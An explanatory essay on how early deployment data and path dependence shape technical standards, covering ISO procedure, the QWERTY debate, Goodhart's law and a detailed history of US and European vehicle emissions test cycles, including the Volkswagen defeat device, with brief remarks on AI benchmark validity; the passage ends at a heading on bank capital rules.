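# How early operating data decides what technical standards measure, from car emissions tests to AI

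## How a measure enters a standard and why it may stay there

In the 1960s, engineers recorded how cars moved along a route through Los Angeles, and US regulators later based a laboratory exhaust test on that record. Los Angeles traffic from that decade therefore helped determine which cars counted as clean across the country.

When a technology is new, often only a few organisations use it outside the laboratory. These early operators hold nearly all the deployment data, meaning records of how the system behaves and how people use it in practice. When officials or engineers need a way to judge the technology, they tend to choose a quantity that somebody can already count. That quantity becomes a metric once someone specifies how to measure it. It is usually a proxy, because the outcome people care about (damaged lungs, a failed bank, a crash) is slow, rare or hard to observe. Once a committee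 or government codifies the metric by writing it into a standard, regulation or official guidance, other organisations start to build around it. Some of these metrics have lasted for decades, while regulators have replaced others. To understand why, one needs to know how standards are made and an economic theory of why early choices persist.

### What a standards committee does

A standard is a published document that sets requirements or test methods. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) uses the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a standard as an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process" that experts in the subject develop and a recognised professional organisation typically approves and publishes. Agreement matters as much as expertise, and standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO),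 whose members are national standards organisations, exist largely to run the committees that reach it.

An ISO standard begins as a proposal. According to ISO's guide to voting, a simple majority of the committee's participating members must approve it, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts. A working group of independent experts, who do not represent their countries, then writes successive drafts until they agree that they have the best technical solution. Later the national bodies vote on a full draft, which at least 75 percent of those voting must approve, and ISO (2025) gives the same threshold for the confirmation vote on the final text. A draft that fails goes back for more work. The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, notes that ISO also opens its drafts to public comment, while some other bodies show theirs only to members or selected parties.

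Companies do not vote, but their associations can take part. The joint directives of ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, IEC, allow manufacturers' associations, industrial consortia, user groups and scientific societies to join a working group as liaison organisations if they are not-for-profit and have relevant expertise (ISO/IEC, 2026). Associations with members across the world or a broad region may instead join the committee itself, still without a vote, and the committee is then to treat their comments as it treats those of national bodies. The choice of metric is probably decided in the working group, whose members settle what to measure, and how, in the early drafts, before the national bodies vote on the whole document. If a participant brings figures from real use, the other members can question them but can seldom replace them.

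Under the same directives, a revision is a project that goes through the same stages as a new standard. A committee that wants to replace a test method must therefore win 75 percent approval again, from members whose laboratories may already own the equipment for the old one.

In *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, Schiff (2026) explains that a voluntary standard becomes mandatory in practice when a law refers to it. The law might state a general duty, such as making a product safe, and leave the method of demonstrating compliance to the standard. Legislators delegate because they have little time and limited expertise. Schiff cites an analysis of major US laws from 1947 to 2016 in which more than 99 percent gave meaningful responsibility to agencies. Delegating to a standards body creates a second point at which change can be delayed.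 If the law names a particular edition, then even after the committee publishes a better test, companies must still pass the old one until somebody amends the reference.

### Four choices inside one metric

Suppose a committee has to write a rating for phone batteries. It must choose what to measure, perhaps the hours until the phone shuts down, and set the test conditions, such as screen brightness and room temperature. It must also decide how much video, talk and idle time to include in the test, so it wants data on how owners use their phones. In the first years, only one or two manufacturers will have that data. Finally, the committee must set a threshold for the number of hours that earns a label or permission to sell.

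Public debate tends to focus on the threshold because it is a single number and anyone can see whether it is strict. Other choices, such as the test conditions, can matter more. If a battery test is calibrated on data from office workers who charge their phones at their desks, a phone can pass a very demanding threshold and still die halfway through a nurse's night shift. The threshold is also easier to change. A regulator can raise it quickly and still use every old result, whereas new test conditions make the old results useless for comparison. A metric that has been revised many times may therefore have changed only in its threshold.

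Some standards have no threshold. Schiff separates process-based standards, which require an organisation to follow certain steps, from outcome-based standards, which set a performance target and let the organisation choose how to meet it. Several AI standards on robustness and bias lie in between, since they describe what to test but often don't set a number to reach. Such a standard can still settle the first three choices, and whoever adds a threshold later will inherit them.

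### Path dependence

The theory of why early choices persist became famous largely through the example of the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent six years from 1867 improving a typewriter and rearranging its keys so that the typebars would clash less often. The arms maker Remington began manufacturing it in 1873, and Remington's mechanics nearly completed the QWERTY layout. The machine sold badly at first. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, and rival machines without typebars offered other layouts. One of these layouts, the "Ideal" keyboard, had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

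David's explanation centers on touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. Machines and typists' training now had to match, which David calls technical interrelatedness. There were also economies of scale, because QWERTY machines became more useful to employers as more typists learned the layout, and the skill became more useful to typists as more of the machines came into use. Finally, the investment in training was hard to reverse. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily unlearn a layout, so manufacturers adopted the one typists knew. Path dependence is the general name for the way early, sometimes accidental, choices affect which outcomes are later possible or likely.

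Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modeled the idea. He showed that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, random early events can lead an economy to settle on one that is not necessarily efficient and is hard to dislodge with ordinary taxes or subsidies. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reproduce a small table from Arthur's article that contains most of the argument. It shows the payoff to an adopter of technology A or B, according to how many people have already adopted that technology.

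| Earlier adopters | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 40 | 14 | 16 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 70 | 17 | 25 |
| 80 | 18 | 28 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first adopter chooses A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. The next adopter does the same. After ten adoptions, A's payoff has risen to 11, while B's is still 4 because nobody has tried it. Each choice is sensible, but it also increases the subsidy needed to persuade the next adopter to choose B, from a little more than 6 at the start to more than 16 after a hundred adoptions of A. Yet if A and B had each been adopted 30 times, their payoffs would be equal, and with further adoptions B's would be higher. After a hundred adoptions, B's payoff would have been 34, compared with 20 for A.

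The number of adoptions at which A becomes a mistake depends on how one reads the payoffs in the table. If everybody's payoff rises as later adopters join, as on a telephone network, B is the better choice for any group much larger than thirty. If each person keeps the payoff of the day they joined, the early users of B never make up for their poor start, and B's combined payoff overtakes A's only after more people have adopted. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, put that point at fifty adoptions, but it is nearer sixty if payoffs rise evenly between the rows of the table.

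Chance plays no part in this table, because the adopters are all alike and A always wins. It enters in a version that Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had worked out earlier. Two kinds of adopter arrive in random order, half of them with a natural preference for A and half for B, and each takes whatever pays best on the day. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers who have already chosen each technology. A person who leans towards B gets a + s·n_A from choosing A and b + s·n_B from choosing B, where b is larger than a, and s is the gain from each earlier adopter. That person goes over to A as soon as

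n_A − n_B > (b − a) / s.

From then on both kinds of adopter choose A, so its lead can only grow. A run of early adopters who prefer A can bring this about, and the run can be short if natural preferences are slight and adopters gain a lot from choosing what others have chosen.

A metric also becomes more useful as more people use it. EH.net's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of track gauge, which is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines share it. Similarly, a test result is more useful when a buyer or regulator can compare it with many others. Each year of use also extends a historical series that a new metric would break. Laboratories buy equipment and train staff for the test, and changing it would mean amending every law or contract that cites it. A rival metric that tracks the harm better starts without these advantages, like technology B with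 its payoff of 4.

In one respect, the comparison understates the problem with metrics. Arthur's adopters suffer the loss themselves when they settle on A. The users of an exhaust test are carmakers, laboratories and agencies, and a poor test may suit them well enough. The harm falls on the people who breathe the exhaust, who are not among the adopters in the table.

### The case against lock-in

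The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed this theory since 1990, starting with the keyboard. David had relied on US Navy experiments of the 1940s, in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis tracked down the navy's report and judged it rigged in Dvorak's favour. They write that Dvorak himself, a lieutenant commander, supervised the study. In *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (2001), a largely sympathetic review of their work, Lewin mentions only a strong suspicion that Dvorak took part. Lewin adds that Dvorak owned the patent, and that a more careful government study by Earle Strong in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak over retraining them on QWERTY. David has since said that he meant the story as an illustration. QWERTY did persist, but the evidence that it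 was a costly mistake is weak.

Home video, the other common example, counts against the theory. Sony's Betamax had a two-year start on VHS. In the summer of 1977 RCA began to sell a VHS machine that could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. Experiments have not supported the theory either. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who reported in 2009 that participants in laboratory markets could have stayed with an inferior product but never did.

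Liebowitz and Margolis object that Arthur's table leaves out what people do to avoid such losses. An owner of technology B, such as a patent holder, can pay the first users to take it and recover the money from later ones. If nobody owns B, users can agree to move together, or a large user can move alone. Adopters who can see the whole table and expect well over thirty others to join them will choose B on the first day. The table also requires B to start out worse than A and improve faster, and Liebowitz and Margolis see little reason why two rival standards should differ in that way. For A to win when B is known to be better, somebody must fail to profit from that knowledge, and adopters must consider only their next payoff. Liebowitz and Margolis call these conditions very restrictive.

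This seems a good reply for markets in consumer goods, but it is weaker for metrics. Liebowitz and Margolis concede part of the reason when they write that nobody in lawmaking quite fills the role of the entrepreneur who gets rich by selling a better solution. They are "less sanguine" about escaping bad paths where law evolves from earlier law. A public test method rarely has an owner who could subsidise its first users and recoup the money later. It is also easy to imagine someone knowing better and doing nothing, which seems odd in a market, because the early operator whose records show that a metric misses the harm may be the company that the metric makes look good.

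Even in law, though, the first version of a rule does not always last. Liebowitz and Margolis cite work by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein on US state statutes recognising limited liability companies. The states tended strongly towards uniform provisions, but the earliest version of a provision was not especially likely to become the common one.

Liebowitz and Margolis also sort claims of path dependence into three degrees by the loss involved, and this classification applies well to metrics.

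In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but causes no loss, because it was as good as any other. If a committee sets a test room's temperature at 20 °C when 22 °C would have worked equally well, laboratories may use 20 °C for fifty years without anyone being worse off.

In second-degree path dependence, a choice that was right given what was known at the time leads to a loss that nobody could have foreseen. People regret the choice and find it expensive to undo. A metric would fit this category if it tracked the harm well in the products of its day but not in a later design.

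Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable loss. It occurs when somebody knew, or could have found out, that another metric would do better; there was a workable way to adopt it; and the benefits exceeded the costs, including the cost of administering the change. The opportunity may have existed when the committee first chose the metric, or it may exist now. Because a metric's age and imperfections do not prove such a loss, one would look for a dataset, a memorandum or a rejected proposal from the time, together with an estimate of what the alternative would have cost.

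Liebowitz and Margolis take "lock-in" in the literature to mean being stuck with something inferior when people know of a better option and could switch without great expense. For standards, it is more practical to define lock-in broadly, as the state in which changing an established choice costs more than those able to change it are willing to bear. Such lock-in can be harmless or even sensible. It causes an avoidable loss when changing the metric would bring benefits greater than its cost, but the people who could make the change would pay for it and others would benefit.

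### Whether the metric tracks the harm

How long a metric lasts matters much less if the metric is good. A metric can be poor from the start if it has low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Abdu and Jacobs recall the headlines when OpenAI's language model GPT-4 passed the bar exam, and point out that practising law is different from passing the exam. The exam is a tolerable proxy for human candidates, because someone who passes has usually picked up other things a lawyer needs. There is no guarantee that a language model has done the same, so its score can be accurate while the conclusion people draw from it is wrong. Construct validity has become a more pressing question as AI developers take a large part in designing the tests, or benchmarks, for their own systems.

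A measure can also become less useful after it is adopted. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. In its popular form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. A call centre that counts calls per hour may learn something useful about its staff. If it starts paying them by that number, some will hang up on difficult callers, and managers will learn much less from the count even though it is still accurate. A legal threshold similarly gives a manufacturer a reason to pass the test as cheaply as possible. Schiff sees this risk in outcome-based standards generally, because the freedom that allows inventive solutions also allows gaming.

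Three questions therefore apply to every case, from car exhaust to AI. Who held the data when the committee or agency made its choices? Did the metric track the harm at the start, and did it still do so after companies began optimizing for it? What did it take to change the metric, whether a committee vote, an amended law, a public scandal or a better test that somebody was willing to pay for?

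## 1965 to 2017: laboratory driving cycles and what they missed

A car's exhaust depends heavily on how someone drives it, so a limit in grams per mile means little without a standard way of driving. Regulators therefore specify a driving cycle, a fixed second-by-second speed schedule. In the laboratory, a driver follows the schedule with the car's wheels on the rollers of a dynamometer while equipment collects the exhaust.

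Carmakers were the first to study Los Angeles traffic for this purpose. In April 1956 a committee of their trade association began a large survey of driving in the city and used it to develop a test sequence of 11 driving modes, according to *Before the Muskie Act*, Ate Up With Motor's history of early emissions law. But the US cycle that lasted was based on a public agency's records.

In the autumn of 1965, California's air-quality researchers sent seven vehicles, from a 1957 Ford to a 1966 Chevy II, around a 12-mile loop near their laboratory in downtown Los Angeles. There were five drivers, according to Hagerty's *Fifty years ago, the government decided to clean up car exhaust*. The researchers had chosen the loop, which they called the LA4, to represent their own commutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later described how they chose it in its *Final Technical Report on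 Aggressive Driving Behavior* (1995). Laboratory staff recorded their commutes in a 1964 Chevrolet fitted with instruments, then tried nearby streets until they found a route that put the engine through a similar mix of speeds and loads. *Laboratory Simulation of Driving Conditions in the Los Angeles Area* (Hass, Sweeney and Pattison, 1966) reports that one car was used to find the route and seven of different sizes to check a laboratory cycle against it.

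The sample covered only morning commutes in one city by employees of one laboratory, but nobody there had a commercial interest in selling cars.

### From twelve miles to 1,372 seconds

The speeds in the federal schedule come from later drives. Around 1970 the EPA wanted a test based on speed rather than on engine readings, and six drivers from its West Coast laboratory each drove a 1969 Chevrolet around the LA4 route. Their trips took 35 to 40 minutes. One driver accelerated much harder than the rest, according to the EPA's *Federal Test Procedure Review Project* (1993), and the engineers discarded that recording. The other five were surprisingly alike, so the engineers chose the one whose duration was closest to the average. It had 28 stretches of movement separated by stops and averaged 19.2 mph.

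The recording was too long for a typical trip. A survey of Los Angeles drivers, described in the American Petroleum Institute's *A Survey of Average Driving Patterns in the Los Angeles Urban Area* (1970), had covered 2,464 valid trips and put the average at 7.5 miles. In *Development of the Federal Urban Driving Schedule* (1973), Kruse and Huls explain how the engineers shortened the recording to that length while preserving features such as average speed and idling time. They cut several of the 28 stretches entirely and trimmed others. The finished schedule has 18 stretches and covers 7.46 miles in 1,372 seconds, at an average of 19.6 mph.

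The engineers also had to fit the schedule to their equipment. Their belt-driven dynamometers could not handle changes in speed of more than 3.3 mph per second, so the engineers reduced the acceleration or braking in the schedule wherever the Chevrolet had exceeded that limit. At 3.3 mph per second, a car takes 18 seconds to reach 60 mph.

Finally, the engineers ran cars over both the short schedule and the full one and found that the emissions correlated very closely. This was a sensible check that 7.46 miles of the recording gave much the same answer as 12, but it didn't test whether the recording resembled American driving. Several of the engineers' decisions had made it smoother. They had dropped the most aggressive driver, picked a typical trip from the rest and flattened its sharpest moments. Those choices are reasonable for representing average driving, but they are a problem if a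 few seconds of unusual driving produce a large part of the pollution.

The schedule became the federal test for cars and light trucks of the 1972 model year. Its official name is the Urban Dynamometer Driving Schedule (UDDS), but engineers still call it the LA-4. Other countries also adopted it. DieselNet's *FTP-72 (UDDS)* lists its name as ADR 27 in Australia and A10 in Sweden.

For 1975 models the EPA added a warm start. After the full schedule the car stands for ten minutes with its engine off, and the driver then repeats the first 505 seconds. This version is known as the FTP-75, after the Federal Test Procedure of which it is the core. The laboratory collects exhaust in three bags, and the result in grams per mile is

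E = 0.43 × (C + S) / d₁ + 0.57 × (H + S) / d₂,

where C is the mass of a pollutant in the first 505 seconds after a cold start, S the mass in the rest of the schedule, and H the mass in the repeated 505 seconds. The distances d₁ and d₂ are each about 7.5 miles. The weights matter because a cold catalytic converter, the device that cleans the exhaust, does very little. In effect, they treat 43 percent of trips as starting cold and 57 percent as starting hot.

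### Engines tuned to the schedule

The cycle's lack of hard accelerations may not have mattered much for the first cars tested on it. It began to matter when three-way catalytic converters and computer-controlled engines spread in the early 1980s. A three-way converter can remove over 98 percent of unburned fuel (hydrocarbons), 99 percent of carbon monoxide and 90 percent of nitrogen oxides, but only when the engine burns about 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel. With slightly too much fuel, there is not enough oxygen left to remove the carbon monoxide.

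Manufacturers kept their engines close to that ratio throughout the federal test. Under heavy load, which the test hardly included, their software added fuel. This enrichment gave more power and protected the engine and converter from overheating, but no regulation made engineers account for the pollution it caused.

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, tested ten recent cars on harder accelerations than those in the federal test. It calculated that adding a single 16-second acceleration to the federal test could double the carbon monoxide result and raise hydrocarbons by nearly 20 percent. Carmakers later reprogrammed some of their own cars to remove the fuel enrichment. In one hard acceleration, eight of these cars emitted an average of 2.05 grams of carbon monoxide per second without enrichment and 21.95 grams with it. Eight seconds at the higher rate produces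 about 175 grams, roughly what the federal limit of 3.4 grams per mile allowed over 50 miles.

Software could also run an engine with too little fuel for the converter to remove nitrogen oxides. Two cars in the carmakers' test programme, a Ford Escort and an Oldsmobile Custom Cruiser, had a setting that did this to save fuel during fast, steady driving, raising the air-fuel ratio to about 17 to 1. The Custom Cruiser spent no time in this setting on the federal test. On a 1,400-second cycle that the EPA had built from fast and aggressive driving, it spent 351 seconds there and emitted more than half of its nitrogen oxides in that time. The Escort spent 34.5 seconds in the setting on the federal test and 358.5 seconds on the 1,400-second cycle, where that time accounted for over 70 percent of its nitrogen oxides.

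None of this proves that designers intended to evade the law, since they might have wanted a car to save fuel on the motorway without thinking about the test. But enrichment was avoidable, because Mercedes already sold some models that never used it. The practice fits Goodhart's law whatever the motive.

A dispute over Cadillacs showed how hard it could be to distinguish tuning from cheating. The federal test ran with the air conditioning off. In *U.S. Announces $45 Million Clean Air Settlement with GM* (1995), the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that General Motors had put illegal devices into 470,000 Cadillacs, causing them to emit as much as three times the permitted carbon monoxide. When the recall began, the department explained that the excess occurred when drivers used the climate control (U.S. Department of Justice, 1996). GM said in the trade magazine WardsAuto that customers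 had complained of stalling with the air conditioning on, and that extra fuel cured the problem. The government objected that the extra fuel flowed whenever the climate control was on, even if the compressor was not running. In WardsAuto's *Cadillac recall to cost GM 45 million*, the company calls the affair a "matter of interpretation" of the rules on driving outside the test. GM was partly right, because the rules barely covered such driving, but a new computer chip cut the excess by more than half.

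### What the EPA found when it looked at the road

In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that vehicles face tests reflecting "actual current driving conditions", and it gave the EPA 18 months to review its procedures and revise them as necessary. The agency soon found that it had too little data to say how far driving had moved away from the test cycle it had adopted two decades earlier. Its best American source of second-by-second speeds was a 1983 study of 47 drivers in Columbus, Ohio, who had each borrowed one of three cars.

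In 1992 the EPA, the two carmaker associations and California's regulator worked together to collect new driving data. They fitted recorders to 294 privately owned cars in Baltimore and Spokane, and a partner project added 101 in Atlanta. Patrol cars with laser rangefinders also followed drivers in Baltimore, Spokane and Los Angeles.

| | Federal schedule | Recorded cars in three cities |
|---|---|---|
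| Average speed | 19.6 mph | 25.9 mph |
| Highest speed | 56.7 mph | over 95 mph |
| Hardest acceleration | 3.3 mph per second | 16.7 mph per second |
| Distance between stops | 0.41 miles | 0.88 miles |
| Length of trip | 7.5 miles | 5.0 miles |

In the first results, from Baltimore alone, about 18 percent of driving time fell outside the combinations of speed and acceleration in the schedule. Across all three cities the figure was nearly 13 percent. Even in Los Angeles, driving no longer matched the LA-4. The patrol cars there recorded an average of 28 mph, although they kept to chosen routes and may have missed slower streets.

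Some of the errors made the test look too harsh. Its driving schedule was faster than real trips in the first few minutes, and fewer than 25 percent of real starts were made with a cold engine, compared with 43 percent in the formula. But only about 30 percent of real starts were made with a converter hot enough to work at once, compared with the assumed 57 percent. A converter cools much faster than an engine, and almost 40 percent of real stops lasted between ten minutes and two hours, a length the test did not include.

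To measure how the differences affected pollution, the EPA ran eight recent cars over new cycles built from the survey and weighted the results by how common each kind of driving was. Compared with the federal schedule run with a warm engine, real driving added 0.04 grams per mile of hydrocarbons other than methane, 2.8 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.08 grams of nitrogen oxides. The increase in carbon monoxide was large compared with the legal limit of 3.4 grams per mile. Eight cars is a small sample, but a larger programme run by the carmakers gave broadly similar averages.

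Fast and aggressive driving accounted for 31 to 58 percent of the increase, depending on the pollutant. The agency was surprised to find that a substantial part of the rest came from fairly ordinary driving, on a cycle close to the LA-4 in speed and acceleration but with more small fluctuations. Some engines evidently responded to slight movements of the accelerator pedal that the smooth federal trace did not require.

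### The supplemental test of 1996

The EPA kept the LA-4 and looked for a way to supplement it. One candidate cycle represented the types of driving missing from the LA-4 in their true proportions, but it lasted 1,400 seconds, much of it steady cruising that yielded little information. Another proposal would have limited departures from the ideal mixture of air and fuel, which amounted to telling manufacturers how to control their engines. The agency settled on the US06, a 600-second cycle of fast driving and hard acceleration assembled from segments of recorded trips. Better dynamometers had made such a test possible.

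The EPA's *Final Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1996) added the US06 and the SC03, which together form the Supplemental Federal Test Procedure. A car drives the SC03 with its air conditioning on after a ten-minute stop. The rule covered 40 percent of each manufacturer's new cars and lighter trucks in the 2000 model year, all of them by 2002, and all heavier light trucks by 2004. Full coverage came about 14 years after Congress had asked for a revision within 18 months.

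The final rule also did less than the agency had first intended. In its *Proposed Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1995), the EPA expected to cut emissions from cars and light trucks by 8 percent for hydrocarbons other than methane, 18 percent for carbon monoxide and 14 percent for nitrogen oxides. By October 1996, the expected cuts had fallen to 2, 11 and 9 percent. The final rule left out a proposed test after stops of up to an hour, which was meant to address emissions caused by the catalytic converter cooling, and it started two model years later than proposed.

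Between the two versions, carmakers had tested 32 newer vehicles on the US06 and run three more programmes on air conditioning, one of them at the wrong humidity. The EPA based its final limits partly on their results, which was reasonable because its own figures came mostly from cars built to an older standard. In the 1960s, a state laboratory had recorded the commutes on which the LA-4 was based, but the EPA now relied heavily on measurements that the regulated companies had chosen to make.

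New cars are still tested on the LA-4, which is based on the speeds of a Chevrolet driven in Los Angeles traffic around 1970. The EPA calls it "the city test" on its web page *Dynamometer Drive Schedules*, last updated in July 2025. The Federal Test Procedure still consists of that schedule, a ten-minute pause and a repeat of the first 505 seconds.

### The case for keeping a fixed cycle

A fixed cycle lets two laboratories expect similar results from the same car, and it lets a regulator compare this year's model with last year's. The EPA considered laboratory testing necessary for certification and enforcement because it could repeat tests reliably only in a laboratory. If tests weren't repeatable, a manufacturer facing a recall could blame the weather or traffic for a bad result.

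A stable test also allowed regulators to tighten the limits again and again. National Academies Press' *Motor Vehicles As a Source of Ozone Precursors*, a chapter from a US National Research Council report, sets out the federal limits for cars. Here they are in grams per mile, with an uncontrolled car for comparison:

| Model year | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
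| Before controls | 14.7 | 84.0 | 4.1 |
| 1972 | 3.0 | 28.0 | no limit |
| 1975 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 1994 | 0.25 (without methane) | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The 1994 limits were below the emissions of an uncontrolled car by 98 percent for hydrocarbons other than methane, 96 percent for carbon monoxide and 90 percent for nitrogen oxides. Between 1972 and 1981, the carbon monoxide limit fell by 88 percent while the test's speed schedule stayed the same, as one would expect if limits are easier to change than test conditions.

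Those percentages are for legal limits on the test, so they are not enough to show that the air improved. Estimates of total emissions are better evidence, though according to the National Academies Press chapter they have tended to be too low for vehicles. Between 1986 and 1995, the distance Americans drove rose by 32 percent, while emissions from road vehicles fell by about 31 percent for volatile organic compounds (mostly hydrocarbons), 20 percent for carbon monoxide and 2 percent for nitrogen oxides. Per mile, emissions fell by roughly 48, 39 and 26 percent, respectively. Ozone, the main irritant in smog, fell by about 1 percent a year after adjustment for the weather.

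The LA-4 was a flawed proxy for real driving, but it did a great deal of good. To pass it, manufacturers had to fit catalytic converters and control fuel precisely, and that equipment also worked during most driving outside the test. A better cycle would have been hard to run on the dynamometers of 1972. It could have prevented some emissions later, once dynamometers had improved and engine computers could treat hard acceleration differently. The amount is uncertain, but the EPA's estimate that its 1996 rule would cut carbon monoxide by 11 percent gives a rough idea.

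### Europe's gentler cycle

Europe's test is harder to defend. It began in 1970 as a city cycle of steady acceleration, steady speed and steady braking, which ran a 195-second pattern four times and never went above 50 km/h. Around 1990 regulators added a 400-second section for roads outside town, with a brief peak of 120 km/h. The combined cycle, later called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), lasted 1,180 seconds and covered 11 km. In one acceleration, the car took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h. The strongest acceleration in the cycle was just over 1 metre per second squared, compared with the American cap of about 1.5.

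European governments also used the test to measure fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions. Many countries taxed cars according to the official carbon dioxide figure. In 2009 the European Union set binding limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, with fines for exceeding them.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the official figures with fuel records from drivers and company fleets. It found that cars sold in 2001 used about 8 percent more fuel on the road than on the test. The gap grew to 38 percent for 2013 cars and about 42 percent for 2015 cars, then levelled off, at 39 percent for 2017 cars.

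The gentle cycle alone does not explain why the gap grew after 2001, because the cycle did not change. Some of the growth came from technology that suited the test. The NEDC had the car standing still for about a quarter of the time, so a system that switches the engine off at stops saved more fuel in the test than it did for many drivers. The rest came largely from the way manufacturers prepared cars. They could test with a fully charged battery and favourable tyres, and they measured the air and rolling resistance that the laboratory then reproduced on its rollers. Much of this was legal, and each small allowance became more valuable once measured carbon dioxide emissions affected taxes and fines.

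The result was worse for nitrogen oxides. The European limit for diesel cars fell from 0.50 grams per km in 2000 to 0.08 in 2014, a cut of 84 percent. Yet in 2014 the ICCT reported that the newest diesel cars it had data for emitted, on average, about seven times the new limit on the road, slightly more than the old limit had allowed. The test's repeatability and comparability were of little help here, because its results were consistent but of very little use for estimating nitrogen oxide emissions on the road.

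### How a car recognises a test

The ICCT wanted to know whether diesel cars did better in the United States, where the limits were stricter, so it commissioned West Virginia University to measure three of them. In 2013 the university's engineers put portable analysers in the cars and drove them on public roads, mostly in California. A BMW generally stayed within the limit for nitrogen oxides. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded it by a factor of 15 to 35, and a Volkswagen Passat by a factor of 5 to 20. Both Volkswagens passed when they were tested on the California regulator's rollers.

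After the university published its results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a software update. California kept testing and still found excess emissions. Regulators refused to approve the 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen explained the excess, and in September 2015 the company admitted that its software contained a defeat device, a feature that weakens the pollution controls outside the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen later agreed to fines of roughly $20 billion (The Washington Post, *General Motors to pay nearly 146 million for excess car emissions*, 2024).

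Such software works because a laboratory test is predictable. The EPA publishes the schedule as a text file with one speed for every second. A car on rollers accelerates and brakes, but nobody turns the steering wheel. According to the EPA, Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. When these matched a test, the engine ran with its full controls on nitrogen oxides; otherwise it switched to a road setting with much weaker controls. The software did not need to identify tests perfectly, because if it treated a quiet drive as a test, the car only ran cleaner than usual for a few minutes.

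Simpler versions were decades old. Some of Volkswagen's 1973 models had switches that turned off pollution controls at low temperatures, according to The Independent, and the company settled for $120,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The federal test is run between 68 and 86 °F, so a temperature switch can turn the controls off on a winter road and leave them on in the laboratory, without a computer. In a later settlement, described by the EPA, seven makers of heavy diesel engines agreed to spend more than $1 billion over 1.3 million engines with devices that let them pass the test but pollute more in use.

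Regulators had plenty of warning. In its 1995 proposal, the EPA asked for comments on whether more sophisticated vehicle computers called for a new rule requiring emission controls to work in proportion under conditions that no test covered. The EPA's contact for the proposal was John German, who, according to Hagerty, helped to uncover the Volkswagen scandal after leaving the agency. Companies had always been able to find out how their engines behaved on the road. By 2013, measuring equipment that fit in the boot of a car let people outside government and industry, including university researchers, do the same.

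### The tests of 2017

Europe introduced two new tests in September 2017, at first for new models. The Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) replaced the NEDC in the laboratory. Its cycle for ordinary cars lasts 1,800 seconds, covers 23 km and reaches 131 km/h, and was based on driving recorded in several countries. The procedure also narrowed the allowances for preparing a car. In the second test, a driver takes the car on public roads through town, country and motorway traffic for at least an hour and a half, with portable equipment measuring its emissions. The speeds vary with the trip, so software can no longer rely on recognising a known sequence.

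These changes were under way before the scandal, though it made delay harder to justify. Work on the WLTP had begun in the late 2000s, and European governments approved the first part of the road test in May 2015, four months before Volkswagen's admission.

Road tests are less exact than laboratory tests because no two drives are alike and portable instruments are less precise, so the law had to allow a margin. At first, cars could emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per km on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. This was generous, but much lower than the seven times the limit that the ICCT had found.

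The European Union had written its carbon dioxide targets for the years up to 2020 in terms of the old cycle, the NEDC. To keep results comparable with those targets, officials had to convert each car's WLTP result into an estimate of what it would have scored on the NEDC. Compliance therefore still depended on the old cycle for three years after the WLTP replaced it.

For fuel consumption, regulators took a different approach from the road test and put a meter in the car. Since January 2021, new cars in the European Union with combustion engines have had to record the total fuel they burn and the distance they travel. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2024) explains how officials match these records with the official value for each car and calculate the gap. For cars first registered in 2021, the Commission found that petrol cars used about 24 percent more fuel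 than their WLTP value and diesel cars about 18 percent more. (It treats plug-in hybrids separately, because their result depends on how often owners charge them.)

This looks like roughly half the gap of 39 to 42 percent in the NEDC's last years. The comparison is loose, because the ICCT's figures came from drivers and company fleets and the Commission's came from meters. The gap is still large for a procedure meant to come closer to real driving. The law now requires the Commission to monitor it, to keep it from growing as the last one did.

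Who holds the data is again an issue with the meters, because manufacturers collected all the figures for 2021 cars, either over wireless connections or when owners came in for a service. Owners could refuse. Some manufacturers reported on more than 20 percent of their newly registered cars and others on less than 1 percent. Since May 2023, governments have been required to provide a second source by reading the same meters at roadworthiness inspections. None submitted figures in 2022, when doing so was voluntary.

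## 1994 to 2026: one bank's risk measure becomes the global capital rule

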